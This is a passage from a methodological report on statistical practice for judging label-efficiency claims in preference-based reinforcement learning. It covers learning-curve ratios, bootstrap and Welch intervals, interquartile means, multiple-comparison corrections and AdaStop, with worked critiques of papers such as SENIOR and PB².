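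The conversion only works over a range of budgets where each doubling adds about the same amount, and most curves flatten. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) treats error as locally close to linear in 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Under that rule, going from 100 to 400 examples reduces error by twice as much as going from 400 to 1,600. A method that needs a quarter of the labels would lead by twice as much at 100 examples as at 400 (own calculation). We should therefore estimate s from budgets close to those in the comparison.

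### Flat curves and crossing curves

Solving the conversion for the saving gives f = 2^(gap/s), so a small error in the slope s can cause a large error in f. In the illustration, ten runs at each of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels would put the slope of one method between about 0.05 and 0.15. A gap of 0.20 would mean a 16-fold saving if the slope were 0.05, but a 2.5-fold saving if it were 0.15 (own calculations).

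A flat curve makes the saving in labels impossible to estimate. If A scores 0.90 with any budget from 500 to 4,000 labels, and B scores 0.90 with 500, B might need as many labels as A or only an eighth as many. Curves can be flat at the top, where the agent has learned all it can, or at the bottom, where it has too few labels to learn anything.

Real learning curves often give an imprecise estimate of how many examples a method needs, or no estimate at all. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and estimates how many training examples a probe needs to reach half of its total improvement. It gives no estimate for 68 flat curves, 49 of them from tests on which the probe never did better than chance. For a third of the other 424 curves, the 95% interval for the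 number of examples spanned more than a factor of ten.

The navigation results in *PB²* show what can go wrong with preference data. The table gives average returns over five runs for PB², PEBBLE, and Hu and colleagues' QPA. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | 4 labels | 6 labels | 8 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −141 | −179 | −127 |
| QPA | −406 | −285 | −235 | −112 |
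| PEBBLE | −324 | −156 | −196 | −165 |

If we draw straight lines between the data points, QPA needs 8.4 labels to match PB²'s score with four, or 2.1 times as many. It needs 9.5 labels to match PB²'s score with six, or 1.6 times as many, and 9.8 to match its score with ten, which is about the same number. PB² also did worse with eight labels than with six, so its curve crosses a score of −160 at three different label counts.

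PEBBLE never reached PB²'s six-label score, even with ten labels, so the saving over PEBBLE appears to be a factor of more than 10/6, or 1.7. But with six labels each, PB² led PEBBLE by only 15 points, about half the standard error of that difference (own calculations). Because PEBBLE's curve is nearly flat from six labels on, a score gap that could easily be due to chance produces a sizeable label ratio.

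### SENIOR's fourfold claim

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a typical efficiency claim. Its method asks the teacher about pairs of clips in which a robot arm clearly moves, and in different directions. It also rewards the agent for going to rarely visited places that resemble preferred clips. The method was tested on six simulated arm tasks with an error-free simulated teacher, and every method was run five times. The better of its two versions, M-SENIOR, succeeded in 97% of attempts on average, against 70% for the best rival. This is good evidence that M-SENIOR scores higher at the label budgets used.

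The claim about labels rests on less evidence. Ni and colleagues also compared final success rates with 150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, but only on two of the tasks, Door Lock and Window Open. They conclude that SENIOR is at least four times as efficient. Their example is Door Lock, where M-SENIOR came close to 100% success with 250 labels and the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

A grid with four budgets (150, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels) can produce only a few ratios. If M-SENIOR reached the target with 250 labels but not with 150, its true requirement is between 150 and 250. If a rival reached the target with 1,000 labels but not with 500, its true requirement is between 500 and 1,000. Even if the scores contained no noise, the rival could need anywhere from 2 to 6.7 times as many labels as M-SENIOR (own calculation). "At least four" times as many follows only for rivals that were still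 below the target with 1,000 labels.

The target success rate is also close to 100%. In the main results for Door Lock, which used 250 labels according to the appendix, M-SENIOR succeeded in 98% of attempts and QPA in 90%. Each method had five runs of ten test episodes, so M-SENIOR succeeded 49 times out of 50 and QPA 45 times. A standard test of those counts gives p = 0.20, even if it treats all 50 episodes as independent, which they are not. If the target were 90%, QPA would already reach it with 250 labels, and a fourfold saving would require M-SENIOR to reach it with about 63, far below the smallest budget tested (own calculations). The differences were larger on Window Open, where M-SENIOR succeeded in 90% of attempts, the best rival in 78% and PEBBLE in 20%.

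Ni and colleagues also report that M-SENIOR kept improving with more labels while some rivals did not, and suggest that the rivals' queries brought in noisy feedback. But the simulated teacher in this experiment makes no mistakes, and random variation between training runs could produce the same pattern. With the illustrative slope and standard deviation, the average score over five runs would fall about 19% of the time when the label budget doubles, even though the true score rises (own calculation).

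SENIOR probably needs fewer labels than most of its rivals on these two tasks, but the factor of four is one reading from a coarse grid of label budgets. A better design would use more budgets on the steep part of the curve, such as 60, 90, 125, 180 and 250 labels. This need not take more runs in total, because a line fitted through all the budgets uses every run.

### An interval for the ratio

Researchers can put an interval on a label saving by bootstrapping the whole curves:

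1. Choose the target score before looking at the new method's results, somewhere on the steep part of the older method's curve.
2. For each method and budget, redraw the runs with replacement. If a single run supplies scores at several budgets, redraw whole runs, because all the points on its curve share the same luck.
3. Average the redrawn runs to get one curve per method. If there is good reason to think that more labels never hurt, smooth out any dips.
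4. Find the budget at which each curve reaches the target, using straight lines between points on a scale of doublings. Divide A's budget by B's.
5. If only B reaches the target, record the ratio as "more than" A's largest budget divided by B's requirement. If only A reaches it, record "less than" in the same way, and if neither does, record the ratio as undefined.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. If more than 2.5% of the results are of the "more than" kind, the interval may have no upper end, and the paper should report it as open. It should also report how often the ratio was undefined.

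Such intervals can be very wide. Suppose two methods have straight, parallel curves with the illustrative slope and standard deviation, and researchers run each five times at SENIOR's four budgets. If the estimated saving is 4, its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 29 (own calculation from a formula for ratios, treating the standard deviation as known). The bootstrap would probably give a narrower but less trustworthy interval, because Colas and colleagues found that it produces too many false positives with five runs.

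### Studies that vary the budget

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) reports a more careful budget study. Its method learns directly from comparisons, without a reward model. Eight attempts start from the same state, and at each time step the teacher compares how every pair of attempts went from that step on. Yu reduced the number of comparisons and trained ten times at each budget. One version of the method adds a critic, a network that predicts each comparison from the two situations alone, so that an action gets no credit for a lucky starting position. The table shows the percentage of the full-budget score that each version kept.

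| Task and version | One pair at every step (15% of labels) | All pairs at every tenth step (10%) | Both reductions (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, basic | 98 | 102 | 98 |
| LunarLander, with critic | 98 | 102 | 100 |
| Half-Cheetah, basic | 81 | 99 | 83 |
| Half-Cheetah, with critic | 69 | 77 | 64 |

Yu wrote down the tests and predictions before the runs and used Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds when there are more tests. If all twelve comparisons in the table count as one group, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, and the thresholds for the others rise step by step. Yu predicted that the critic would make the method more label-efficient, but its lead on Half-Cheetah shrank from 715 points with all the labels to about 225 with 10% of them (own calculation).

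On LunarLander the curve is flat over the whole range. Using 1.5% of the labels is a 67-fold reduction (own calculation), but this mostly shows that the full label budget was far larger than the task needed. On Half-Cheetah the basic version did better with 10% of the labels than with 15%, because it used them differently in the two cases. A label saving therefore depends on how the labels are used as well as how many there are.

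Ten runs still leave considerable uncertainty. If the reduced-budget runs varied as much as the full-budget ones, the 99% for the basic version on Half-Cheetah has a 95% interval from about 85% to 113% (own calculation). Yu also tested whether comparisons do as well as numerical rewards, within a margin of 10% of the improvement over a random policy, and the result was conclusive on only one of four tasks. An earlier test with three seeds had suggested that the method was unusually insensitive to its settings, but Yu dropped that claim when ten seeds didn't support it.

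The labels in the budget test were also free of mistakes. In a separate test with the full budget on LunarLander, flipping a quarter of the labels at random reduced the basic version's score from 262 to 70. A teacher who makes mistakes may therefore leave much less room to cut the budget.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 labels on a walking task, with five runs for each combination of budget and group of experts. Its method, TTP, learns how far to trust each expert and reverses the answers of any who are consistently wrong. With mostly reliable experts, scores largely levelled off by 2,000 to 3,000 labels. The budget study covers only TTP, so it cannot show that TTP needs fewer labels than another method, but it does show that a saving would be easier to detect at smaller budgets. A comparison at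 5,000 labels would probably miss even a twofold saving, because scores had largely levelled off by about half that number.

Hosseini and colleagues also report that an expert who is always wrong is more useful than one who answers at random, because TTP can reverse the wrong answers. In their example with 500 labels, the scores were 533 and 263. The difference averaged 98 over the four such pairs they could compare, so the other three averaged only about 41 (own calculation). With five runs per combination, the example probably overstates the typical effect.

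### Tenfold and thousandfold savings

Work on language models reports much larger savings. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the language model continually as labels arrived, and chose comparisons partly by how uncertain the reward model was. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. A tenfold saving is more than three doublings, so moderate training noise would be less likely to hide it than a 1.5-fold saving.

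Asghari and colleagues also expect 1 million labels to match 1 billion with the older method, a thousandfold saving. Unlike the tenfold figure, which is a result, this is a forecast that depends heavily on the shape of a curve at budgets nobody has tried. The older method's curve would have to continue for 12.3 doublings beyond 200,000 labels. If that curve is a straight line on a scale of doublings, a slope 10% steeper than the estimate would reduce the saving to about 460-fold, and a slope 10% shallower would raise it to about 2,600-fold (own calculations).

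The number of labels saved also depends on the baseline and on what the labels are used for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to label. For DPO, the better selection methods needed substantially fewer pairs to reach similar performance. Reward models improved more gradually, needing 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset, and random selection worked well for them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares one active selection rule for DPO with random choice at equal budgets and finds random choice hard to beat. Tests of whether a method saves labels by asking better questions should therefore always include random questions as a baseline.

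### When the labels come from people

Human labels add a source of variation that more training runs cannot remove. A hundred runs on one person's labels would show precisely how well a method works with that person's judgments, and nothing about how it works with anyone else's. If k people each provide labels for m runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{annotator variance}}{k} + \frac{\text{run variance}}{k \times m}$$

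Annotator variance is how much the expected score differs from one person's labels to another's. The table uses an illustrative standard deviation of 0.10 between annotators, and 0.18 between runs as before. The last column treats each person's average as one observation (own calculations).

| People | Runs per person | Standard error | Distance from average to end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
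| 1 | 15 | 0.110 | Cannot be estimated |
| 3 | 5 | 0.074 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.11 |

Every row has 15 runs, but the interval with 15 people is about a third as wide as with three. Comparing standard errors alone understates this advantage, because three people give a very poor estimate of how much people differ. In online methods such as PEBBLE, people label the behaviour of each run's own agent, so every run needs new labels. Using 15 people therefore takes no more labels than using three, though it does take more recruiting and instruction.

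Researchers can remove part of the annotator variance by having the same people label for both methods. A strict annotator who lowers both methods' scores equally does not change the difference between them. Using the same people does not help when some people's feedback suits one method better, and there is evidence that this happens. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recorded feedback from 50 people who had moved a rating up and down while watching an agent learn. The older method, GUIDE, trains a reward model to predict the ratings themselves. Pref-GUIDE Individual turns ratings given within about five seconds of each other into preferences, on the grounds that people's standards drift over longer periods.

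Pref-GUIDE Individual and GUIDE both trained a separate reward model for each person. With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE on all three games. With all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE on one game, Find Treasure. A study that recruited only people like the top 15 would have reported that Pref-GUIDE Individual was better on every game.

Ji and Chen also tested a version in which the 50 reward models vote on each preference. This version did best with both groups. But its agents all depend on the same pool of voters, so their scores are weak evidence of how the method would do with a different pool.

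Most recent studies of label efficiency use no human labels at all, or very few.

| Study | Source of labels | People | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Program | None | 5 |
| *PB²*, navigation tasks | Program | None | 5 |
| Yu | Program, and a language model in one pilot | None | 10, and 5 in the pilot |
| Hosseini and colleagues, budget study | Program imitating five experts | None | 5 |
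| *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, real robot | Person | Apparently 1 | Not stated |
| Ji and Chen | People | 50 | Apparently 1 per person |

The robot experiment in *Video-Based Optimal Transport* used five labels to teach an arm to lift a banana and ten to teach it to open a drawer. The new method lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts, and a standard method with the same labels succeeded in five. A difference at least that large would occur about 35% of the time if the two policies were equally good (own calculation). The experiment shows that the method can work with one person's labels, but not that it needs fewer labels from people in general.

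Shin and colleagues used six people in their maze study, which is enough for a rough estimate of annotator variance. Later studies could use that estimate for planning.

### Finding the power by simulation

The sample-size formula covers one comparison at one budget. It does not cover a design with several budgets, several people and an interval for a ratio, but a short program can estimate the power of such a design:

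1. Write down a plausible true curve for the older method, such as average scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels.
2. Choose the smallest saving worth detecting and shift the curve to the left by that factor to get the new method's curve. For a fourfold saving, this adds 0.20 at every budget.
3. Create an imaginary study. Draw an effect for each person, here with a standard deviation of 0.10, and add noise for each run, here with a standard deviation of 0.18. If pilot runs are available, draw the noise from their actual deviations, so that failed runs appear as often as they really do. Keep the scores between 0 and 1.
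4. Analyse the imaginary study exactly as planned for the real one, including the bootstrap and any correction for multiple tests. Record whether it supports the claim.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of studies that support the claim is the power. With 1,000 repetitions and a power near 80%, the standard error of this estimate is 1.3 percentage points (own calculation).
6. Set the saving to 1, so that the methods are equally good, and run the program again. The test should now declare a difference in about 5% of studies. If it does so in 10%, the planned analysis is faulty and more repetitions won't fix it.
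7. Change the numbers of people, runs and budgets until the power reaches 80% at the lowest cost.

Researchers should first try the program on a case whose answer is known. For a fourfold reduction in labels at a single budget, with different people for each method, 15 people with one run each should give a power of about 73%, and three people with five runs each only about 30% (own calculations, without the limits at 0 and 1). If the program gives similar figures, researchers can add the other budgets and the ratio. They should then repeat the calculation with half the slope and a standard deviation 1.3 times as large, because both values are guesses until the runs are finished. With half the slope, a design that looked adequate may need four times as many runs.

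## Reporting intervals and testing differences

After the runs finish, researchers must summarize each method's scores, report the uncertainty, and decide whether the methods differ. Two groups give advice that seems to conflict. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for experiments with 3 to 10 runs per task and advise against significance tests. Colas and colleagues recommend a significance test, Welch's t-test, and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups had different numbers of tasks in mind.

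### Summaries for several tasks

The table below gives invented scores for two methods with the same label budget, trained four times on each of three tasks. A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. All results derived from the table are this report's own calculations.

| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object | 0.20, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.20, 0.30 |
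| Walk | 0.56, 0.44, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.76, 0.58, 0.70 |
| Press a button | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.85, 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 |

Agarwal and colleagues mainly recommend summarizing results with the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of a method's scores pooled from all tasks after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. Method A has 12 scores, so three are dropped at each end. The remaining six are 0.25, 0.44, 0.50, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.80, and their average is 0.53. Method B's IQM is 0.65, a lead of 0.12.

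A single very high score can't distort the interquartile mean (IQM) as it can an ordinary mean, and the IQM uses more of the data than a median does. It is also less biased than the median in small experiments. For the Atari algorithm SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by 0.006.

The stratified bootstrap puts an interval on the lead:

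1. For each task and method separately, draw four runs at random from the four that exist, with replacement. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both IQMs from the redrawn scores and subtract A's from B's.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for summaries of this kind.
4. Sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

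"Stratified" means the redrawing happens within each task, so every task keeps its four runs. For the table above, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.18. It excludes zero, but it is too narrow because each task has only four runs. An interval that allows for the small number of runs would be about 0.02 to 0.21.

This procedure treats the three tasks as fixed, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about how the methods would do on other tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also redrew the tasks, which were Atari games, the intervals became much wider because scores vary greatly from game to game.

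Three further tools describe aspects that a single average misses. A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that did better than τ. With M tasks, N runs per task, and x_{m,n} for the score of run n on task m, its height is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each score above τ and zero for each of the others. At τ = 0.5, the curve is at 50% for A and 67% for B. B's curve is never below A's, so B is ahead whichever score a reader considers good enough. With many tasks the curves usually cross, and the profile then shows whether a method owes its average to a few excellent runs or to fewer bad ones.

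The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A on the same task, averaged over the tasks. The calculation compares every run of B with every run of A on each task, counting a win as 1 point and a tie as ½. B collects 12.5 of 16 points on the sweeping task, or 78%. It gets 94% for walking and 72% for the button, so its average over the three tasks is 81%. Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to claims of improvement on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. Several had a probability of only 50 to 70%, and one algorithm had a 40 to 50% chance of beating the one it was supposed to improve on. The measure ignores the size of a gain, so a method that is always 1% better gets the same 100% as one that is always twice as good.

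The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually 1. A run that scores 3 counts as having no shortfall, so it can't offset a low score in another run. That makes the gap useful for normalised returns, which can exceed 1. No score in the table exceeds 1, so the gap is 1 minus the mean, which is 0.48 for A and 0.39 for B.

Researchers should choose the main summary statistic before they see the results. On the full Atari benchmark, the algorithms ranked differently under different summary statistics.

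### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The IQM ignores outliers, and in reinforcement learning the outliers are often runs that failed. Suppose ten runs on one task score 0, 0, 76, 78, 79, 80, 81, 82, 84 and 85. Software that trims whole runs rounds a quarter of ten down to two and removes two runs from each end. This drops both failures, so the IQM is 79.3, while the mean is 64.5. A rival that scores 75 in all ten runs would have a lower IQM but a higher mean (own calculations). Someone who can train ten agents and keep the best may prefer the first method, but someone who will train one robot, with labels that took a person a week to collect, should prefer the rival.

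This matters for *B-Pref*, which reports IQMs over ten runs. Failures may be common enough to affect such comparisons. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports rare but catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment tested. In a lunar landing task, some agents flew away from the surface until the episode timed out. In a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately.

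With several tasks, the IQM can also discard most of one task's scores. In the table above, four of the six scores that remain for each method come from walking, because sweeping is hard for both methods and the button task is easy. Three of B's four sweeping runs could have scored zero without changing its IQM.

Papers can easily make failed runs visible by reporting the mean next to the IQM and stating how many runs failed, with failure defined in advance. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the worst quarter of runs. For the ten runs above, this is 0 if the worst quarter means two runs and about 25 if it means three (own calculation), so it reveals the failures either way.

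*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals for readers who care about individual agents. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of all runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence. Unlike a confidence interval, it does not shrink towards zero width as runs are added. However, it requires many runs. An interval from the lowest to the highest score needs 46 runs to cover 90% of all runs with 95% confidence (own calculation).

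### Overlapping intervals

Two methods' 95% intervals can overlap even when the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking whether error bars overlap, as readers often do, can miss a significant difference. Suppose two methods average 60 and 70, each with a standard error of 3 and enough runs to use the multiplier 1.96. Their 95% intervals are 54.1 to 65.9 and 64.1 to 75.9, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2, so the interval for the difference is 1.7 to 18.3, which excludes zero.

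When two independent averages have equal standard errors, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of either average, rather than twice, because their errors partly cancel. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level when it reaches 2.8 standard errors of one average, but the two 95% confidence intervals don't separate until it reaches 3.9. Requiring separate intervals therefore means using a threshold of about p = 0.006. Bars that show one standard error can separate when p is as high as 0.16, so a gap between them doesn't establish significance (own calculations).

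The solution is to compute an interval for the difference itself, as Agarwal and colleagues do when intervals overlap. With five runs on the 26 Atari games, their interval for the gain in median score from DER to DrQ was 0.01 to 0.21. From DrQ to SPR it was −0.09 to 0.18, so either of those two could be better.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the methods are equally variable. With averages x̄, standard deviations s and numbers of runs N, the test computes

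$$t = \frac{\bar x_B - \bar x_A}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{N_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{N_B}}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_A^2}{N_A} + \dfrac{s_B^2}{N_B}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_A^4}{N_A^2(N_A-1)} + \dfrac{s_B^4}{N_B^2(N_B-1)}}$$

The first quantity, t, is the difference between the two methods measured in standard errors. The second, the degrees of freedom, reflects how precisely the runs estimate the standard deviations, and it determines how large t must be for the difference to be statistically significant.

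The first worked example had five runs per method on one task, averages of 60 and 70, and standard deviations of 10. Dividing the difference of 10 by its standard error of 6.3 gives t = 1.58. With 8 degrees of freedom (ν) the threshold is 2.31, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.15). The 95% interval is 10 ± 2.31 × 6.3, or −4.6 to 24.6 (own calculations). The p-value is below 0.05 exactly when this interval excludes zero, but the interval is more useful to print because it also shows how large the difference could be.

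The choice of procedure can change the conclusion. In the five-run pilot with two versions of DDPG, Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1), but the bootstrap interval for the same runs excluded zero. Colas and colleagues report the interval as 795 to 2,692. The lower end is probably a misprint, since the published standard deviations imply a value near 75 (own calculation), but both values are above zero.

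### Why the two groups disagree

With few runs, the bootstrap understates uncertainty for two reasons. First, it measures spread around the average of the observed runs, which is always closer to those runs than the true average is. With three runs, this makes the standard error about 18% too small. Second, it doesn't account for how imprecisely a few runs estimate the spread, whereas the t-test does so by using a higher threshold.

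Pooling many tasks mostly corrects the second error, because every task adds information about the spread, but it does not correct the first. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval for a method's mean score would contain the true mean if scores follow a bell curve and vary equally on every task (own calculations).

| Runs per task | 1 task | 4 tasks | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 85% | 88% |
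| 5 | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues mainly studied the case in the right-hand column, and Colas and colleagues the case in the left-hand column. Their measurements are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals against 200 runs of DER and found that the intervals for summaries of all 26 games were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. For single games, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games even 30 were not enough. This is close to the minimum of 20 runs that Colas and colleagues set.

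Papers on preference-based RL often cover only a few tasks and usually make claims about individual ones. B-Pref has four tasks, and SENIOR was tested on six. For a claim about one task with five or ten runs, Welch's interval is better. For a summary of several tasks, the stratified bootstrap is reasonable from about ten runs per task. With fewer runs, researchers can use a higher nominal confidence level, such as 98%, as Agarwal and colleagues hint.

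The dispute over significance tests is more about how people interpret them than about mathematics. Agarwal and colleagues object that tests divide results into significant and not significant, and that readers then take "not significant" to mean "no difference". In their data, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real. They also object that with enough runs, a trivial difference becomes significant. Both objections are sound, but readers can misuse intervals in the same way if they only check whether an interval includes zero. Agarwal and colleagues themselves call a result statistically significant in their appendix when the interval for the probability of improvement excludes 50%.

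Sigaud, who co-authored the papers by Colas and colleagues, teaches both approaches together in the lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*. The slides recommend Welch's test and at least 15 runs alongside the IQM and performance profiles.

Neither approach protects against rare failures that don't occur in the runs. When ten runs of DQN included none of its rare failures, four of the five kinds of interval compared in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* did not contain the true average. The fifth, which assumes very little about the scores, did contain it but was very wide. Detecting a difference from another algorithm with it took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

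### Error rates by test

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide*, Colas and colleagues simulated thousands of comparisons to see how six tests behave. The simulated scores were bell-shaped, grouped in two clusters, or had a long tail on one side. The table covers five of the tests. Its power columns are for bell-shaped scores and a true difference of one standard deviation.

| Test | Power, 5 runs | Power, 20 runs | When false positives exceed 5% |
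|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 27% | 86% | About 10% if one method's scores are skewed; slightly too many with two clusters and under 10 runs |
| Ordinary t-test | 28% | 87% | As for Welch's test, but slightly more often |
| Mann-Whitney | 21% | 86% | Over 10% with two clusters and unequal spread; worse with more runs if only one method is skewed |
| Permutation | 30% | 87% | With very few runs |
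| Bootstrap | 46% | 89% | Far too many below about 40 runs |

The bootstrap's 46% is not an advantage, because a test that produces too many false positives will also detect more real differences. Based on this evidence, Colas and colleagues raised their minimum number of runs for the bootstrap from 20 to 50.

The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores and ignores their sizes. It can fail badly when the two methods' score distributions have different shapes, which is likely if one method sometimes fails and the other doesn't, even though textbooks often recommend the test for scores that do not follow a bell curve. When both distributions had the same skewed shape, with 20 runs and a difference of half a standard deviation, it detected 63% of differences, compared with 40% for Welch's test.

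Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, with a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when the shape of the score distribution is in doubt. The stricter threshold requires about 50% more runs to reach 80% power (own calculation).

They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but this warning probably reflects how they programmed the test. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the scores would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. In the example with averages of 60 and 70, there are 126 ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five. The averages differ by at least 10 points in 23 of them, so p is 23/126, or 0.18. With two runs per method there are only three splits, so p cannot be lower than 0.33. But in the published simulations the test found a difference in about 30% of such comparisons, which is possible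 only if the program leaves the real split out of the count (own calculations). When the program includes it, the test gives at most 5% false positives for two methods with identical score distributions, no matter how few runs there are.

### Seventy-two tests

A paper that compares a new method with 4 baselines on 6 tasks at 3 label budgets can run 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 tests. If all the methods were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 3.6 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%, if the tests were independent. The actual chance is lower because each set of runs of the new method is compared with all four baselines, so one lucky set can produce four false positives together. The average is still 3.6.

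The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, usually 0.05, by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, if there are five tests, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

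| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Significant? | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | No | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.016 | 0.010 | No | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | No | 0.025 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | No | Not reached | No |

Without a correction, four of the five would be significant. Holm's method keeps three and Bonferroni's keeps one.

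Although its thresholds rise, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose three of the five comparisons involve equally good methods. Before the first false positive, at most the two real differences can have been declared significant, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values from equally good methods falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%.

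Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs needed to detect a difference. With 72 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0007, and detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 36 runs per method instead of 16. With five runs per method, a permutation test can't reach this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008 (own calculations). A better plan is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the IQM over all tasks against the strongest baseline at one budget, and to report the other 71 as descriptive results. The same problem arises with language models, for example when testing 20 variants of DPO with a correction for multiple comparisons.

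Learning curves also add tests, because researchers can compare two methods at every evaluation. Colas and colleagues suggest choosing a rule beforehand, such as declaring a method the winner if it is significantly better at more than half of the last 100 evaluations. With that rule, halving the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.025 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring a winner at 5% or less.

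### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding five runs at a time until an ordinary test is significant nearly triples the rate of false positives by 25 runs, as the earlier calculation showed. *AdaStop* allows for the repeated testing. For two methods, the procedure of Mathieu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose the batch size N, the largest number of batches K, and the overall error rate, usually 5%.
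2. Train N new agents with each method.
3. Compute the difference between the methods' total scores so far. Then shuffle the method labels within each batch, up to 10,000 times, and recompute the difference each time.
4. Declare a difference if the real one is so extreme that only a small share of the shuffles match it. Each batch may use up roughly 5%/K of the error rate.
5. Otherwise train another batch. After K batches, stop and report that the test found no difference.

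With batches of five runs per method and a limit of six batches, the first test's share of the allowed error rate is 0.8%. Ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so only the most extreme split passes. AdaStop can therefore stop after five runs per method only if every run of one method beats every run of the other (own calculation).

AdaStop moderately reduces the average number of runs needed. Mathieu and colleagues reused the 192 runs each of SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah. With batches of four and a limit of five batches, AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and needed 12 runs per algorithm on average. Fixed tests needed 15 for 80% power. But a researcher who uses AdaStop in this way has to be able to run each algorithm 20 times, because some experiments will reach the limit.

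With more than two methods, AdaStop tests all the pairs together and removes each pair once it is decided, while keeping the chance of any false positive at 5%. That guarantee covers distributions, not averages, so in simulations where two methods had equal averages but one usually scored slightly low and occasionally very high, AdaStop declared a difference up to 20% of the time. Mathieu and colleagues advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30. They regard combining results from several tasks as an open problem, so a study with six tasks needs a further correction, such as testing each task at an error rate of 5%/6.

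### Sharing seeds between methods

A paired comparison, which subtracts the two methods' scores seed by seed, becomes more precise as the correlation ρ between those scores rises. The variance of the average difference over n pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

The paired test needs a higher threshold because it estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores. With five pairs, it gives a narrower interval than an unpaired test only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.3, or 0.14 with ten pairs (own calculations).

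The correlation between runs that share a seed is often small. Colas and colleagues treat RL runs as unpaired. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of results. This happens because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences that result grow during training.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) used shared seeds throughout. Its agents pursue several goals, such as speed and low energy use, and "preference" means the weights given to those goals, not a person's choice between clips. Hindsight relabeling replaces the weights the agent was asked to follow, as recorded in stored experience, with the trade-off it achieved. Across 36 combinations of algorithm and task, most with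 16 seeds each, relabeling made results worse in 19 and better in one.

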